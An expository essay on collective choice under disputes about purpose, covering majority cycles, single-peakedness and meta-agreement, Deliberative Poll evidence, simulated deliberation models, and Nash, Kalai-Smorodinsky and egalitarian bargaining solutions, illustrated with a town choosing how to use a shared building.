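Kopecky and Betz conclude that groups run a serious risk of inconsistency when they are highly diverse, but not when they are polarised. Their conclusion about polarisation holds only for very highly polarised groups. Moderately polarised groups contradicted themselves about 70% of the time, as often as the most diverse groups.

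Their explanation is that large clusters keep the majority consistent. If more than half the members belong to one cluster, whatever they all agree on becomes the majority view. Those shared views are consistent with one another because each member's own views are. Groups in close agreement form one large cluster, and highly polarised groups form two. In a diverse group, the clusters are too small to have this effect, so a different combination of members may decide each statement, as happens in the town's cycle.

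More than half the members held exactly the same views in only 2% of the groups in the diversity version and 15% in the polarisation version, so this simpler explanation probably doesn't account for the result.

Consistent results can still be unfair. If 51 people split into two completely opposed camps, the camp of 26 wins all 20 votes, so the results are consistent but the other 25 people get nothing they voted for. A diverse group might contradict itself partly because no single camp controls every vote.

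More arguments didn't remove the risk. Among the most diverse groups, inconsistency became more common as the arguments ruled out more positions, because a majority formed from many small clusters was less likely to arrive at a consistent position by chance. This is a reason to doubt that a group can reach consistent majorities just by collecting arguments. But the members never changed their minds in the simulation, so it doesn't show what discussion would do.

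These percentages don't estimate how often real groups contradict themselves, because Kopecky and Betz deliberately created groups across the whole range of diversity and polarisation. Groups drawn at random would mostly have had medium diversity and low polarisation. They also had in mind experts who agree on which arguments are valid and have a view on every statement. But the meeting group might refuse to vote on how quiet a reading room should be, because it doesn't think the building needs one.

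Kopecky and Betz suggest that a group in this position could limit its advice to points where it has a consistent majority, or issue separate sets of recommendations. The town could do something similar by adopting the divided building and letting each group record its own view of what the building is for.

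## Discussion that produces a shared way of framing the choice

The voters in the last section never changed their minds. If the residents talked before voting, some of them might revise their rankings, and the cycle could disappear even though the groups still wanted different things. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that a small change can be enough.

### Black's result

Black called a group's rankings single-peaked if the options can be arranged on one line so that each person likes an option less the further it lies from her favourite in either direction. Any one person's ranking fits some line, since she could arrange the options from best to worst, so the condition is only informative about a group, where the same line has to fit everybody.

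As List (2002) explains in *Two concepts of agreement*, Black proved that a group like this has an option that no other can beat. Suppose five members of the study group are choosing a closing time for a reading room, and their favourites are 6, 7, 8, 10 and 11 p.m. The middle favourite is 8. If someone proposes a later time, the three people who favour 6, 7 and 8 will vote for 8. If someone proposes an earlier time, the three who favour 8, 10 and 11 will vote for 8. The same reasoning works for any odd number of people.

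Another advantage is that if the group always picks the middle favourite, nobody gains by lying about her own. Hervé Moulin proved this in 1980, and List, Luskin and colleagues mention it in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013). The member who wants 11 could claim to want midnight, but the middle would still be 8. She could change it only by claiming a time earlier than 8, which would move it further from 11.

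Neither result contradicts the impossibility theorems of Arrow and of Gibbard and Satterthwaite, which concern methods that must work for every possible combination of rankings, whereas Black's result covers only some. Most groups won't fit a line perfectly, but List cites studies suggesting that cycles are unlikely even if only 75% of members, or somewhat fewer, fit one.

### Agreeing on the question

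List distinguishes two kinds of agreement. People agree substantively to the extent that they rank the options the same way. They have a meta-agreement if they agree on which dimension the choice is about, even if they favour opposite ends of it.

Some supporters of deliberative democracy had hoped for substantive agreement. Jon Elster, describing this view in 1986, wrote that rational discussion would tend to make preferences unanimous, making a vote unnecessary. List thinks this is often unrealistic. People may agree about what a new industrial development would do to the environment and still disagree about whether the economic benefits matter more. He also cites William Gehrlein's finding that partial convergence on the answer does less to prevent cycles than one might hope.

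List thinks it is more realistic for discussion to produce agreement on the question. He and the political theorist John Dryzek developed this proposal in a 2003 article. They suggest that discussion could make rankings single-peaked in three steps:

1. People settle on one dimension for thinking about the choice.
2. They agree where each option lies on it.
3. Each person picks a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it.

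List and colleagues illustrate the steps with a choice of energy source. People might come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment. They learn that coal is cheap but dirty, wind power is clean but expensive, and natural gas is in between. Someone who cares most about the environment then ranks wind first, gas second and coal last. List says that, in simplified terms, the steps raise a question of values, a question of fact and a question of rationality, and he expects the question of values to be the hardest.

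Suppose the three groups in the town come to see their choice as one between quieter and busier buildings, judged by how many people come at once. The reading room is at the quiet end, the workshop, with its small classes, is in the middle, and the hall is at the busy end. The study group had preferred the hall to the workshop because the hall is silent on evenings without a meeting. If it judges by crowd size instead, it ranks the workshop second. The other groups' rankings already fit this scale, so they stay the same. The workshop now beats each of the other options by 200 votes to 100. The meeting and training groups prefer it to the reading room, and the study and training groups prefer it to the hall.

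The cycle has gone, but the groups could have ended it by settling on a different dimension.

| What the choice is about | Order of the plans | Group that changes its ranking | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many people come at once | Reading room, workshop, hall | Study group | Workshop |
| How much noise the building makes | Reading room, hall, workshop | Training group | Hall |
| How much fixed equipment it holds | Hall, reading room, workshop | Meeting group | Reading room |

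In each row, one group swaps its second and third choices, and the plan in the middle of the line wins. A person who can steer the discussion towards one of these dimensions therefore has as much power as a chair who controls the order of the votes. This power might also be harder for the groups to notice, because nobody has to announce an agenda.

The divided building raises a further problem, because all three groups rank it second. When rankings are single-peaked, each person's second choice has to lie next to their favourite on the line. The divided building would therefore have to lie next to the reading room, the hall and the workshop, but a place on a line has only two neighbours. The groups' rankings can't be single-peaked unless at least one group stops ranking the divided building second.

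If that happened and the groups kept their favourites, the middle member's favourite, a single-use plan, would win. The divided building already beats every other plan without any meta-agreement, so a discussion that placed everyone on a single dimension would replace it with a plan that only one group likes best. A group that already has a majority winner has less reason to look for such a dimension.

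### Evidence from Deliberative Polls

List and colleagues tested whether discussion brings rankings closer to single-peakedness. They used data from Deliberative Polls, in which organisers interview a random sample of people, send them balanced briefing materials and bring them together for a weekend. The participants talk in small groups with neutral moderators, question competing experts, and then answer the interview questions again.

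The data came from nine polls covering 13 issues, and participants ranked three to five options on each issue. The samples ranged from 132 to 343 people. Texas electricity companies commissioned six of the polls, on how to meet demand for power. The others dealt with whether Australia should become a republic, the future of the British monarchy, and two local issues in New Haven, Connecticut: its airport and whether neighbouring towns should share property-tax revenue.

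To measure closeness to single-peakedness, the researchers looked for the line that fitted the most participants. If *m* of the *n* participants fit that line, the score is

$$S = \frac{m}{n}$$

In the town's original cycle, any line fits at most two of the three groups, so *S* is 200/300, or 2/3. That is the lowest possible score for three options if nobody ranks two of them equally. The minimum falls to 1/3 with four options and 2/15 with five, so scores are hard to compare between issues with different numbers of options.

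The researchers expected discussion to make less difference on "high-salience" issues, which had already received a lot of public attention. They also expected larger effects among people who had learned and thought more. They divided participants by their scores on factual questions after the weekend, which served as a rough measure of learning and thought.

| Salience | Issues | *S* before | *S* after | Change | Change among the less informed | Change among the better informed |
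|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 0.486 | 0.627 | +0.141 | +0.133 | +0.209 |
| Moderate | 3 | 0.308 | 0.424 | +0.116 | +0.103 | +0.130 |
| High | 3 | 0.751 | 0.745 | −0.006 | −0.106 | +0.081 |

The last two columns leave out three low-salience issues, for which the surveys had too few factual questions.

Across all 13 issues, *S* rose by 0.101 on average. The largest rise, from 0.515 to 0.803, was on sharing tax revenue in New Haven. The options on that issue had an obvious order, from full local control to compulsory sharing, and few people had thought much about them before.

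Participants didn't generally move towards the same answer. The chance that two randomly drawn participants would have the same first choice fell by 0.046 on average, and rose on only four issues. The researchers wrote that the more participants came to disagree, "the more they come to agree about what they are disagreeing about".

On the high-salience issues, the average combines opposite changes. In the Australian poll, *S* rose from 0.793 to 0.878 among the better informed but fell from 0.860 to 0.682 among the less informed. The line that fitted the most people changed over the weekend, and many of the less informed kept rankings that fitted the old one. Discussion can therefore make a group's rankings less orderly for a while if only some members adopt the new way of seeing the choice.

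There is good evidence that the discussion itself caused the change on at least one issue. In New Haven, half the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed tax revenue first. In both halves, most or all of the rise in *S* for tax revenue happened during the period when they discussed it.

The comparison by knowledge is weaker evidence, partly because a high final score may reflect what someone knew before she arrived. The researchers argue that, under plausible conditions, the final score tracks real learning better than the measured gain does, but the two sets of participants may also have differed in other ways. The comparison by salience includes only three high-salience issues. All three had three options, which left *S* less room to rise, but the pattern remained when the researchers roughly adjusted for this.

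The three moderate-salience issues are the closest to a dispute about purpose. Participants in three of the Texas polls ranked the goals an electricity company should pursue, such as low cost, environmental quality and reliable supply. Their rankings became more orderly after a weekend of discussion, but in two of these polls about two-thirds of participants still didn't fit the best line. A town whose residents had argued about a building for years might also resemble the high-salience cases, where *S* hardly changed overall.

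Discussion did not end a cycle in any of the polls, because every sample had a majority winner both before and after the weekend. The winner changed on eight of the 13 issues. The study is therefore better evidence that discussion changes what people want, and how their rankings fit together, than that groups need discussion to escape cycles.

### What a shared dimension demands

Ottonelli and Porello (*On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, 2012) argue that meta-agreement requires much more than its supporters suggest. Suppose a group agrees to judge policies by how productive they are. Everyone who thinks productivity is good will want the most productive policy, so the group will also agree on which policy to choose. For members to disagree along a single line, the line needs a different value at each end, such as productivity and fairness. Members must also believe that a policy that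 is better by one value is worse by the other.

Even then, the members have to mean the same thing by "fairness" and expect the same results from each policy, or they will rank the policies differently. Ottonelli and Porello point out that many political arguments are about these things. People may all want "equality" and still disagree about whether different retirement ages for men and women would promote it.

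They conclude that agreeing on the question may be harder than agreeing on the answer. For example, feminists and liberals of various kinds in many countries supported gender quotas in the name of equality, though they had very different ideas of what an equal society would look like and did not agree on how to describe the choice.

Ottonelli and Porello also think that meta-agreement conflicts with pluralism. Meta-agreement allows people to rank options differently, but pluralism can also include differences in how people understand the world. Meta-agreement requires them to give up those differences, at least for the decision at hand. It also turns views that are merely different into opposing ones, so someone in the middle of the line holds a compromise between the two ends instead of a distinct view.

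The training group would be in this position if the town decided that the choice was between quiet and busy. It would have to defend the workshop as a sensible balance between the two, when its real reason is that people should be able to learn trades. The group would win the vote, but the town would have adopted its plan without accepting anything the group believes about the building.

Their last complaint concerns people whose rankings don't fit the line. Jonathan Aldred gave the example of someone who likes very short and very long hair but nothing in between. On the theory's behalf, Ottonelli and Porello reply that this person is judging by something other than length, such as whether a haircut looks cool. But until a group looks at how its members rank the options, it knows only that they use the same words, not whether they share a dimension. So it would be too quick to call a person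 with an unusual ranking irrational, because she may never have accepted the group's way of seeing the choice.

This objection is especially serious in disputes about purpose, because a shared dimension would require at least some of the town's groups to set aside their own view of what the building is for. But Ottonelli and Porello are criticising complete meta-agreement, and a group can usually avoid cycles with much less agreement than that.

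Rankings can also be single-peaked when people understand the choice differently, as List points out. Suppose the training group comes to prefer the hall to the reading room because large machines would fit in a hall. All three rankings are then single-peaked along the line from reading room to hall to workshop, even though the study group is thinking about noise, the meeting group about where people can talk freely, and the training group about floor space. The hall wins, but the groups agree no more than before about what the choice is about.

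People may also copy the rankings of politicians they trust. If the politicians' rankings are single-peaked, their followers' rankings will be too. The Deliberative Polls can't fully separate these explanations, because *S* depends only on how people rank the options. The larger gains among better-informed participants suggest that copying doesn't fully explain the results, but they don't show that participants shared a dimension.

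### Simulated discussions

Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, used computer simulations to question whether meta-agreement is what prevents cycles. In the simulations, discussion tended to make group preferences more orderly, but it tended to create cycles when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions. Both results held whether or not the participants reached a meta-agreement.

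Sahrani (2025), in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, a master's thesis, describes the model and repeats part of the study with 51 voters and three options. The voters take turns announcing their rankings, in a random order. After each announcement, every listener picks a new ranking that lies between her own and the speaker's, and makes this quantity as small as possible:

$$b\,d(\text{own},\text{new})^2 + (1-b)\,d(\text{speaker's},\text{new})^2$$

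Here *d* is the distance between two rankings, and *b* is the listener's bias towards her own opinion, from 0 to 1. Rafiee Rad and Roy tried three measures of distance, including a simple count of the pairs of options that two people rank in opposite orders.

In Sahrani's replication, no cycles remained under any of the three measures when *b* was below about 0.73. When *b* was between about 0.73 and 0.85, discussion could create a cycle under the simple measure in a group that didn't have one before.

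The town's rankings help to explain why. Suppose *b* is 0.8, and a resident who ranks the workshop first, the hall second and the reading room last listens to a member of the study group, who disagrees with her about all three pairs. If she keeps her ranking, the formula gives 0.2 × 9, or 1.8. If she reverses one pair, it gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4, or 1.6, which is lower, so she moves one step, to either the meeting group's ranking or the training group's.

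Members of the three groups, however, never change one another's rankings. Any two of them disagree about two pairs, so keeping the old ranking gives 0.2 × 4, or 0.8, which is less than the 0.8 + 0.2, or 1, from moving one step. A town that started with many different rankings could therefore end up with only the three that produce the cycle, because residents will abandon the views most opposed to the speaker's but are too stubborn to move any further.

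Rafiee Rad and Roy also allowed ties in people's rankings. Single-peakedness then no longer guarantees a coherent result, so they looked at a related pattern, single-plateaued preferences, in which someone may have several tied favourites next to one another on the line. Discussion tended to bring groups closer to this pattern. Rafiee Rad and Roy argue that the usual case for meta-agreement doesn't apply to this pattern, so the change needs a different explanation.

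The simulated voters in Sahrani's account of the model don't give reasons or think about what the choice involves. They adjust their rankings only because they hear other people's. The model shows that a willingness to compromise can be enough to remove cycles, but not that real discussions work this way. The warning about bias seems relevant to disputes about purpose, because people are likely to hold firmly to their view of what their work is for.

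Braun, Rafiee Rad and Roy found in *Anchoring as a structural bias of deliberation* that early speakers can influence the result more than later ones, even if everyone is fully rational. In a preprint of the same study, they report that this effect often occurs alongside movement towards single-plateaued preferences. A group's preferences may therefore look more orderly partly because its members have followed the early speakers.

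Participants can also manipulate this kind of discussion, as Sahrani proves. Suppose a member of the study group wants to persuade a neighbour who ranks the hall first, the reading room second and the workshop last. With a bias of 0.6, the neighbour won't change her ranking if she hears the study group's true one. But if the speaker pretends to like the hall least, the neighbour will move halfway towards that false ranking and end up at the study group's true one. Sahrani notes that this may be less of a danger in real life, because people may argue less convincingly for views they don't hold.

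Sahrani then built a model that does include a form of meta-agreement. Each voter has opinions about a set of policies and also estimates where each candidate stands on them. In every round, she replaces her opinions and estimates with weighted averages of everyone's, giving more weight to people she trusts more. This is known as a DeGroot model. For example, if a librarian rates the noise of a workshop at 9 and a trainer rates it at 4, and the librarian gives her own rating a weight of 0.7 and the trainer's 0.3, her new rating is 7.5.

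Sahrani used data from 247 participants in America in One Room, a large deliberative event held before the 2020 US presidential election, and invented candidates for the simulated voters to rank. Cycles became rarer as the simulated voters talked, and *S* rose quickly before levelling off. But the model produced far too much agreement. It predicted individuals' final opinions less accurately than assuming nobody had changed their mind, and Sahrani calls it a "bad approximation" of human deliberation.

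The model also can't show how much of the improvement came from meta-agreement. The voters' own opinions converge at the same time as their estimates of the candidates, so cycles may disappear because they increasingly want the same thing. Because the list of policies is fixed, the voters also never have to work out which dimensions matter, the step List considers hardest.

### Agreeing on which reasons count

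A group could aim for something less demanding than agreement on a single dimension. In *The Ends of Deliberation*, Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007) propose "meta-consensus", in which people accept that the values they disagree about are legitimate, that the beliefs they disagree about are credible, and that they face the same kind of choice. For example, they might agree on which options are acceptable. Agreeing on a single dimension is only one way to reach the third kind of acceptance.

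Niemeyer and Dryzek's example is the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through a tropical part of northeastern Australia that later became a World Heritage area. In 2000, a citizens' jury of 12 people spent four days discussing the road's future. Niemeyer and Dryzek describe four positions.

| Position | Main concern | Does the road help the community? | Does it harm the environment? | Preferred option |
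|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatist | Community | No | No | Leave it as it is |
| Preservationist | Environment | No | Yes | Close it |
| Optimist | Community | Yes | No | Upgrade it |
| Propitiatist | Environment | Yes | Yes | Upgrade it |

All four accepted that both the community and the environment mattered, though they disagreed about which should come first. The jury had five options, from closing the road to covering it with bitumen. By the end, the participants agreed that the real choice was between closing the road and keeping it in some form, but they still disagreed about which to choose.

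The case also shows why a group should be careful about dismissing rankings that don't fit a line. Niemeyer and Dryzek arrange the options by how much access they give, and treat a ranking with closure first and bitumen second as outside the meta-consensus. But someone worried mainly about soil washing off the road might reasonably choose that ranking, because she would want the road closed or, failing that, properly sealed.

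In the town, meta-consensus would require the study group to accept that public meetings and training are legitimate uses of the building. The group wouldn't have to judge all the plans by one feature, which avoids much of Ottonelli and Porello's objection. But the groups could accept all of one another's values and still keep the rankings that produce the cycle.

Niemeyer and Dryzek also want people's preferences to match their reasons, a property they call "inter-subjective rationality". The more two people agree about the relevant considerations, the more they should tend to agree about the options. A later measure, the Deliberative Reason Index, tests this by comparing how far each pair of participants agree on the considerations with how far they agree on the options. A group does well if the two levels of agreement match.

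By this standard, two people who share all their reasons but want different things may have overlooked something, and further discussion could help them find it. But the Bloomfield Track group would score lower because its optimists and propitiatists supported the same option for different reasons. People who disagree about purpose often need this kind of agreement, so the standard seems more useful for finding confusion than for judging whether a compromise is good.

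A group can also meet the standard and still be unable to decide. In the town, members of each group share both their reasons and their rankings, but disagree with the other groups about both. So their preferences match their reasons well, but majority votes between the three single-use plans still form a cycle.

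## Bargaining solutions when each side scores by its own purpose

Even after a good discussion, the groups could respect one another's purposes and still want different plans. A majority vote would let 200 residents decide for the other 100, whereas a bargained plan goes ahead only if every party accepts it. Bargaining theorists have proposed several rules for choosing among the plans everyone would accept. The rules use each side's own scores, so the parties don't have to agree on what the task is for.

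### What a bargaining problem contains

Nash (1950) set out the standard model in *The Bargaining Problem*. It describes a negotiation between two parties by the pairs of scores they could reach by agreeing and the pair they get if they don't, *d* = (*d*₁, *d*₂). A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one of the available pairs. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that an agreement needs everyone's consent, whereas any one party can bring about *d* by refusing.

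Theorists usually assume that the parties can agree to a lottery. A couple who can't choose between the park and the cinema could toss a coin, and each would score the toss halfway between their scores for the two outings. Theorists also assume that at least one agreement is better than *d* for everyone. Nash further assumed that both parties are highly rational, equally good at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. Full information is hard to achieve in a dispute about purpose, because the study group learns how the meeting group scores a plan mainly by asking.

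The model leaves out everything about the dispute except the scores. The standard rules would treat a quarrel over rent and a quarrel over purpose identically if both produced the same scores. Economists call this feature welfarism, and Kıbrıs notes that critics have attacked it. The criticism seems fair for disputes about purpose, since the groups' reasons affect the result only through their scores.

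The town's original case is too symmetrical to show how the rules differ. Every group scores a locked building at 2 and the divided building at 6. No plan or lottery between plans gives the three groups a combined score above 18, so 6 each is the best equal result. All three rules described below would choose the divided building.

### Dividing a floor between two purposes

Suppose instead that the training group finds premises elsewhere, and the other two groups have to divide the floor between a reading room and a hall. Let *x* be the share of the floor for reading. The study group scores a division at *x*, and the meeting group scores it at 1 − *x*², so both scales now run from 0 to 1. Giving up the first tenth of the floor lowers the meeting group's score by only 0.01, but giving up the last tenth lowers it by 0.19. If the groups don't agree, the building stays locked and both score 0.

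The Nash solution picks the agreement that maximises the product of the two gains over no agreement:

$$(u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2)$$

Here *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the two parties' scores. For the floor, the product is *x*(1 − *x*²), which is highest when 1 − 3*x*² = 0. The reading room therefore gets 0.577 of the floor, and the meeting group scores 0.667.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different rule, which takes account of the most that each party could hope for. Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the best scores that each could get from an agreement the other would still accept. The rule gives both parties the same fraction of their possible gain, and makes that fraction as large as it can be:

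$$\frac{u_1 - d_1}{a_1 - d_1} = \frac{u_2 - d_2}{a_2 - d_2}$$

Each group could score at most 1, so the condition is *x* = 1 − *x*², and the reading room gets 0.618.

The egalitarian solution belongs to a family of rules from Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*. It gives both parties the same gain, again as large as possible:

$$u_1 - d_1 = u_2 - d_2$$

In this case it also gives the reading room 0.618, because the two groups have the same possible gain.

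Philosophers have used this theory too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics*, Richard Braithwaite applied Nash's bargaining problem to a question of fair division in a lecture in 1954. David Gauthier later made a bargain between rational people the basis of his moral theory in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He looked at what each party gives up compared with the most it could hope for, and called this its relative concession:

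$$\frac{a_i - u_i}{a_i - d_i}$$

A party's relative concession is 1 minus the fraction of its possible gain that it gets, so it is 0 for a party that gets everything it could hope for and 1 for a party that gains nothing. Gauthier's rule, minimax relative concession, picks the outcome that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. With two parties, it therefore picks the same outcome as Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule. At *x* = 0.618, each group concedes about 38% of its possible gain, and any other division would make one of them concede more.

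### The axioms behind the rules

Theorists compare these rules by their axioms, which are general properties that a bargaining solution might have.

| Axiom | Meaning | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | No other outcome is better for someone and worse for no one | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| Symmetry | Parties in identical positions get identical scores | Yes | Yes | Yes |
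| Scale independence | Changing the unit or zero point of one party's scores doesn't change the agreement | Yes | Yes | No |
| Contraction independence | Removing options that the rule didn't choose doesn't change its choice | Yes | No | Yes |
| Individual monotonicity | New options don't hurt a party if the other's best possible score stays the same | No | Yes | Yes |
| Strong monotonicity | New options never hurt anyone | No | No | Yes |

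Nash proved that his rule is the only one with the first four properties. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced contraction independence with individual monotonicity and proved that their rule is the only one that satisfies the new list. Kıbrıs explains that the egalitarian rule is the only one that satisfies symmetry, strong monotonicity and weaker versions of efficiency and scale independence. It can produce an outcome where one party could still gain without the other losing. Changing the zero point of a party's scale doesn't affect the outcome, but changing the unit can.

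The floor example shows how Nash's proof works. Dividing the study group's scores by 0.577 and the meeting group's by 0.667, which scale independence allows, moves the Nash outcome to (1, 1). No available pair of scores then adds up to more than 2. The proof next considers a larger, symmetrical problem in which the groups can reach pairs on both sides of (1, 1), as long as the two scores don't add up to more than 2. Efficiency and symmetry require the choice in that problem to be (1, 1). Removing the added options brings back the real problem, and contraction independence means the choice is still (1, 1).

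Contraction independence is the most disputed of Nash's axioms. Suppose a fire inspector rules that the reading room can't take more than 0.7 of the floor. The Nash and egalitarian results don't change, since neither went above 0.7. But the most the study group can now get is 0.7, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule cuts the reading room from 0.618 to 0.515. One could call this a fair response to the study group's weaker position, or object that the group shouldn't lose space because of a limit it was never going to reach.

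Nash's rule can also have the odd result that a group loses when a new plan becomes available. Suppose a study group and a meeting group can choose a shared plan that each scores at 0.75, a plan that either group scores at 1 and the other at 0, or a lottery between these. Nash's rule picks the shared plan. An architect then finds a layout that the study group scores at 1 and the meeting group at 0.7. Nash's rule switches to this layout because 1 × 0.7 is more than 0.75 × 0.75, so the meeting group's score falls from 0.75 to 0.7. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would instead use a lottery that gives each group an expected score of 0.769, which is better for both than the shared plan.

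Some of this disagreement comes from different ideas of what a solution is for. The economist Ken Binmore treats Nash's rule as a prediction about self-interested bargainers. *Social Contract II* (Binmore, 1988) defends it with Nash's "demand game", in which both parties simultaneously name the score they want. They get what they asked for if the demands are compatible, and nothing otherwise. If the parties are slightly uncertain about which demands are compatible, their best strategies lead to an outcome close to the Nash solution. Binmore defends contraction independence on the grounds that removing options the parties weren't going to demand gives them no reason to change their strategies.

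Other bargaining procedures can lead to other solutions. Binmore describes a game by Hervé Moulin in which the parties first bid for the right to make a proposal, and the result is the Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome. Binmore finds the game's rules "unnatural" because they need a referee to run a lottery. Patient parties who take turns making offers also end up close to the Nash solution. Groups that want a fair result, not just a prediction, may therefore still disagree about which solution to use.

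### Who decides what happens without an agreement

What each group can do without an agreement may matter more than the choice of rule. Suppose the meeting group could rent a church hall if the talks failed, and scores that outcome at 0.4. The study group still scores no agreement at 0.

The gains are now *x* for the study group and 0.6 − *x*² for the meeting group. Nash's rule maximises *x*(0.6 − *x*²), which gives *x* = 0.447. The egalitarian rule sets *x* equal to 0.6 − *x*², which gives *x* = 0.422. For the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, the study group's largest possible gain has fallen from 1 to 0.775, because the meeting group would refuse anything worse than the church hall. The rule gives *x* = 0.479.

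The table shows the share of the floor that goes to reading under each rule.

| What happens without an agreement | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups get 0 | 0.577 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| The meeting group gets 0.4, the study group 0 | 0.447 | 0.479 | 0.422 |
| The study group gets 0.4, the meeting group 0 | 0.726 | 0.732 | 0.785 |

Within each row, the three rules differ by less than 0.06. The church hall alone changes the result by 0.13 to 0.20, depending on the rule. Under Nash's rule, it raises the meeting group's score from 0.667 to 0.8, even though the group never rents it.

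The no-agreement outcome is often the status quo. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate over the tariff that the country will charge on European goods while it prepares to join. If the talks fail, the old tariff stays and the country doesn't join. A status quo can favour one side so strongly that there is nothing to bargain about. If the building were already a hall, the meeting group would score no agreement at 1 and would have no reason to give up any of the floor.

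The church hall is an example of exit, where a party can pursue its purpose elsewhere. Exit gives an advantage to groups with money or connections, whatever the merits of their view of what the building is for. It also encourages waste, because the meeting group might pay a deposit on a hall it never expects to use, just to get a larger share of the building.

An outside body may also decide if talks fail, and its known preference can then shape the agreement even if it never has to decide. If the council would toss a coin and give the whole building to the winner, each group would score no agreement at 0.5. The reading room's share under the three rules would then be between 0.608 and 0.618, close to the result when the building stays locked. But if both groups thought the council had a 75% chance of choosing the hall, the reading room's share would fall to between 0.366 and 0.385.

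A party might also try to make a failure to agree look worse for the other side. The study group could threaten to tie up the building in court for years. Binmore argues that a threat matters only if there is a reason to believe it. If the study group would be worse off suing than not suing once talks had failed, the meeting group could ignore the threat.

None of the three rules corrects for these advantages, because each measures gains from the no-agreement outcome, however that outcome came about. Theorists can also build unequal power into the rule by giving one party's gain more weight in Nash's product. If the building stays locked without an agreement and the study group's gain has twice the weight of the meeting group's, the reading room gets 0.707 of the floor. This weighting at least makes the inequality visible, whereas an advantage in the no-agreement outcome can be mistaken for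 an ordinary fact about the case.

### Comparing scores between purposes

The egalitarian rule gives both groups the same gain, which makes sense only if a point on one group's scale is worth as much as a point on the other's. Suppose the meeting group still has the church hall, and the study group doubles all its scores without changing its preferences, so that a share *x* of the floor counts as 2*x*. Nash's rule still gives the reading room 0.447, because every product doubles and the same division still has the highest one. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule still gives 0.479, because the study group's actual gain and its possible gain both double. But the egalitarian rule now sets 2*x* equal to 0.6 − *x*², and the reading room's share falls from 0.422 to 0.265.

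There is a good argument that a bargaining rule should ignore changes in a party's utility scale. The scale describes which options and gambles the party prefers, and its unit is arbitrary. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack swap belongings such as a book, a ball and a pen. The solution gives Bill a gain of 12 on his scale and Jack a gain of 5 on his. These numbers don't show that Bill did better, because Nash could have measured Jack's utility in units a tenth as large and reported a gain of 50.

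*Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* adds the practical argument that, under a rule that maximises the sum of utilities, parties could easily manipulate the outcome by rescaling the scores they declare. The egalitarian rule has the same weakness. If the study group halved its scores instead of doubling them, its gains would look smaller and the rule would raise the reading room's share to 0.564.

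Scale independence doesn't prevent other kinds of misreporting. In the earlier case where both groups get 0 without an agreement, the meeting group could claim to score the floor at 1 − *x* instead of 1 − *x*², as if each tenth of the floor mattered equally to it. Both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules would then give each group half the floor. Under Nash's rule, this would raise the meeting group's true score from 0.667 to 0.75. Kıbrıs cites a general result that when parties divide a single good by Nash's rule, each does best to appear as willing to take risks as possible, and if both do so, they get equal shares.

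Because the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules are scale independent, their results don't reflect how much is at stake for each side. Suppose the reading room would be the only warm, quiet place for children from crowded homes, while the meeting group would merely find the hall convenient. If each side's scores keep the same shape, both rules will give the same result as before. Binmore accepts this consequence. He thinks ethical decisions require comparing units of utility between people, and that Nash's rule therefore "has no merit as an ethical concept".

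The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule does compare the parties in one way, by treating 60% of one side's possible gain as equal to 60% of the other's. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* questions the common view that solutions unaffected by changes of unit involve no comparisons between people. In the town, comparing fractions of possible gains would give each conception of the task an equal claim, regardless of how many people it helps or how badly they need it. This is still a judgment about how to compare the purposes, though it might suit groups that want to treat one another's purposes as equally legitimate.

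The town could make the comparison openly by using one of Kalai's proportional rules that fix the ratio between the parties' gains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* describes the ratio as a way to weight the parties' claims, and reports Binmore's view that such rules match Aristotle's principle of distributive justice. If the meeting group has the church hall and the town decides that the study group should gain two points for every point the meeting group gains, the reading room gets 0.564 of the floor.

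But someone has to choose the ratio, which is especially difficult when the dispute is about purpose. In a dispute over shares, people might compare how much better off each party would be. That comparison is harder to make here, because the groups' scores measure how well a plan serves a purpose, and a resident may support the reading room without expecting to use it. Choosing a measure of use would reopen part of the argument about what the building is for, since counting visitors would probably favour the hall and counting hours of use might favour the reading room.

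The groups may not even have scores that measure the strength of their preferences. A member of the study group might know that she prefers a larger reading room but have no idea what gamble she would accept to get it. A rule for two parties that uses only rankings must give the same result whenever the scores change but each party's ranking of the options does not. According to Kıbrıs, Lloyd Shapley proved in 1969 that only two kinds of rule can do this when there are infinitely many options, as there are when the groups can choose any share of the floor. One always favours the same party as much as possible, and the other always chooses no agreement.

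### Laboratory tests

Economists and psychologists have tested whether people's agreements fit the axioms. In *Two-Person Bargaining* (1974), Nydegger and Owen had 30 pairs of male undergraduates bargain face to face. They paid each student a dollar for taking part and assigned ten pairs to each of three tasks.

| Task | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | What all ten pairs did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide a dollar | 50 cents each | 50 cents each | 50 cents each |
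| Divide a dollar, but player 1 can't have more than 60 cents | 50 cents each | 37.5 cents for player 1, 62.5 for player 2 | 50 cents each |
| Divide 60 chips, worth 2 cents each to player 1 and 1 cent each to player 2 | 60 cents for player 1, 30 for player 2 | 60 cents for player 1, 30 for player 2 | 40 cents each |

Nydegger and Owen concluded that symmetry, efficiency and contraction independence held, but scale independence failed. The students divided the chips so that each received the same amount of money, whereas both scale-independent rules predicted that they would divide the chips equally. The egalitarian rule, applied to money, predicts all three results.

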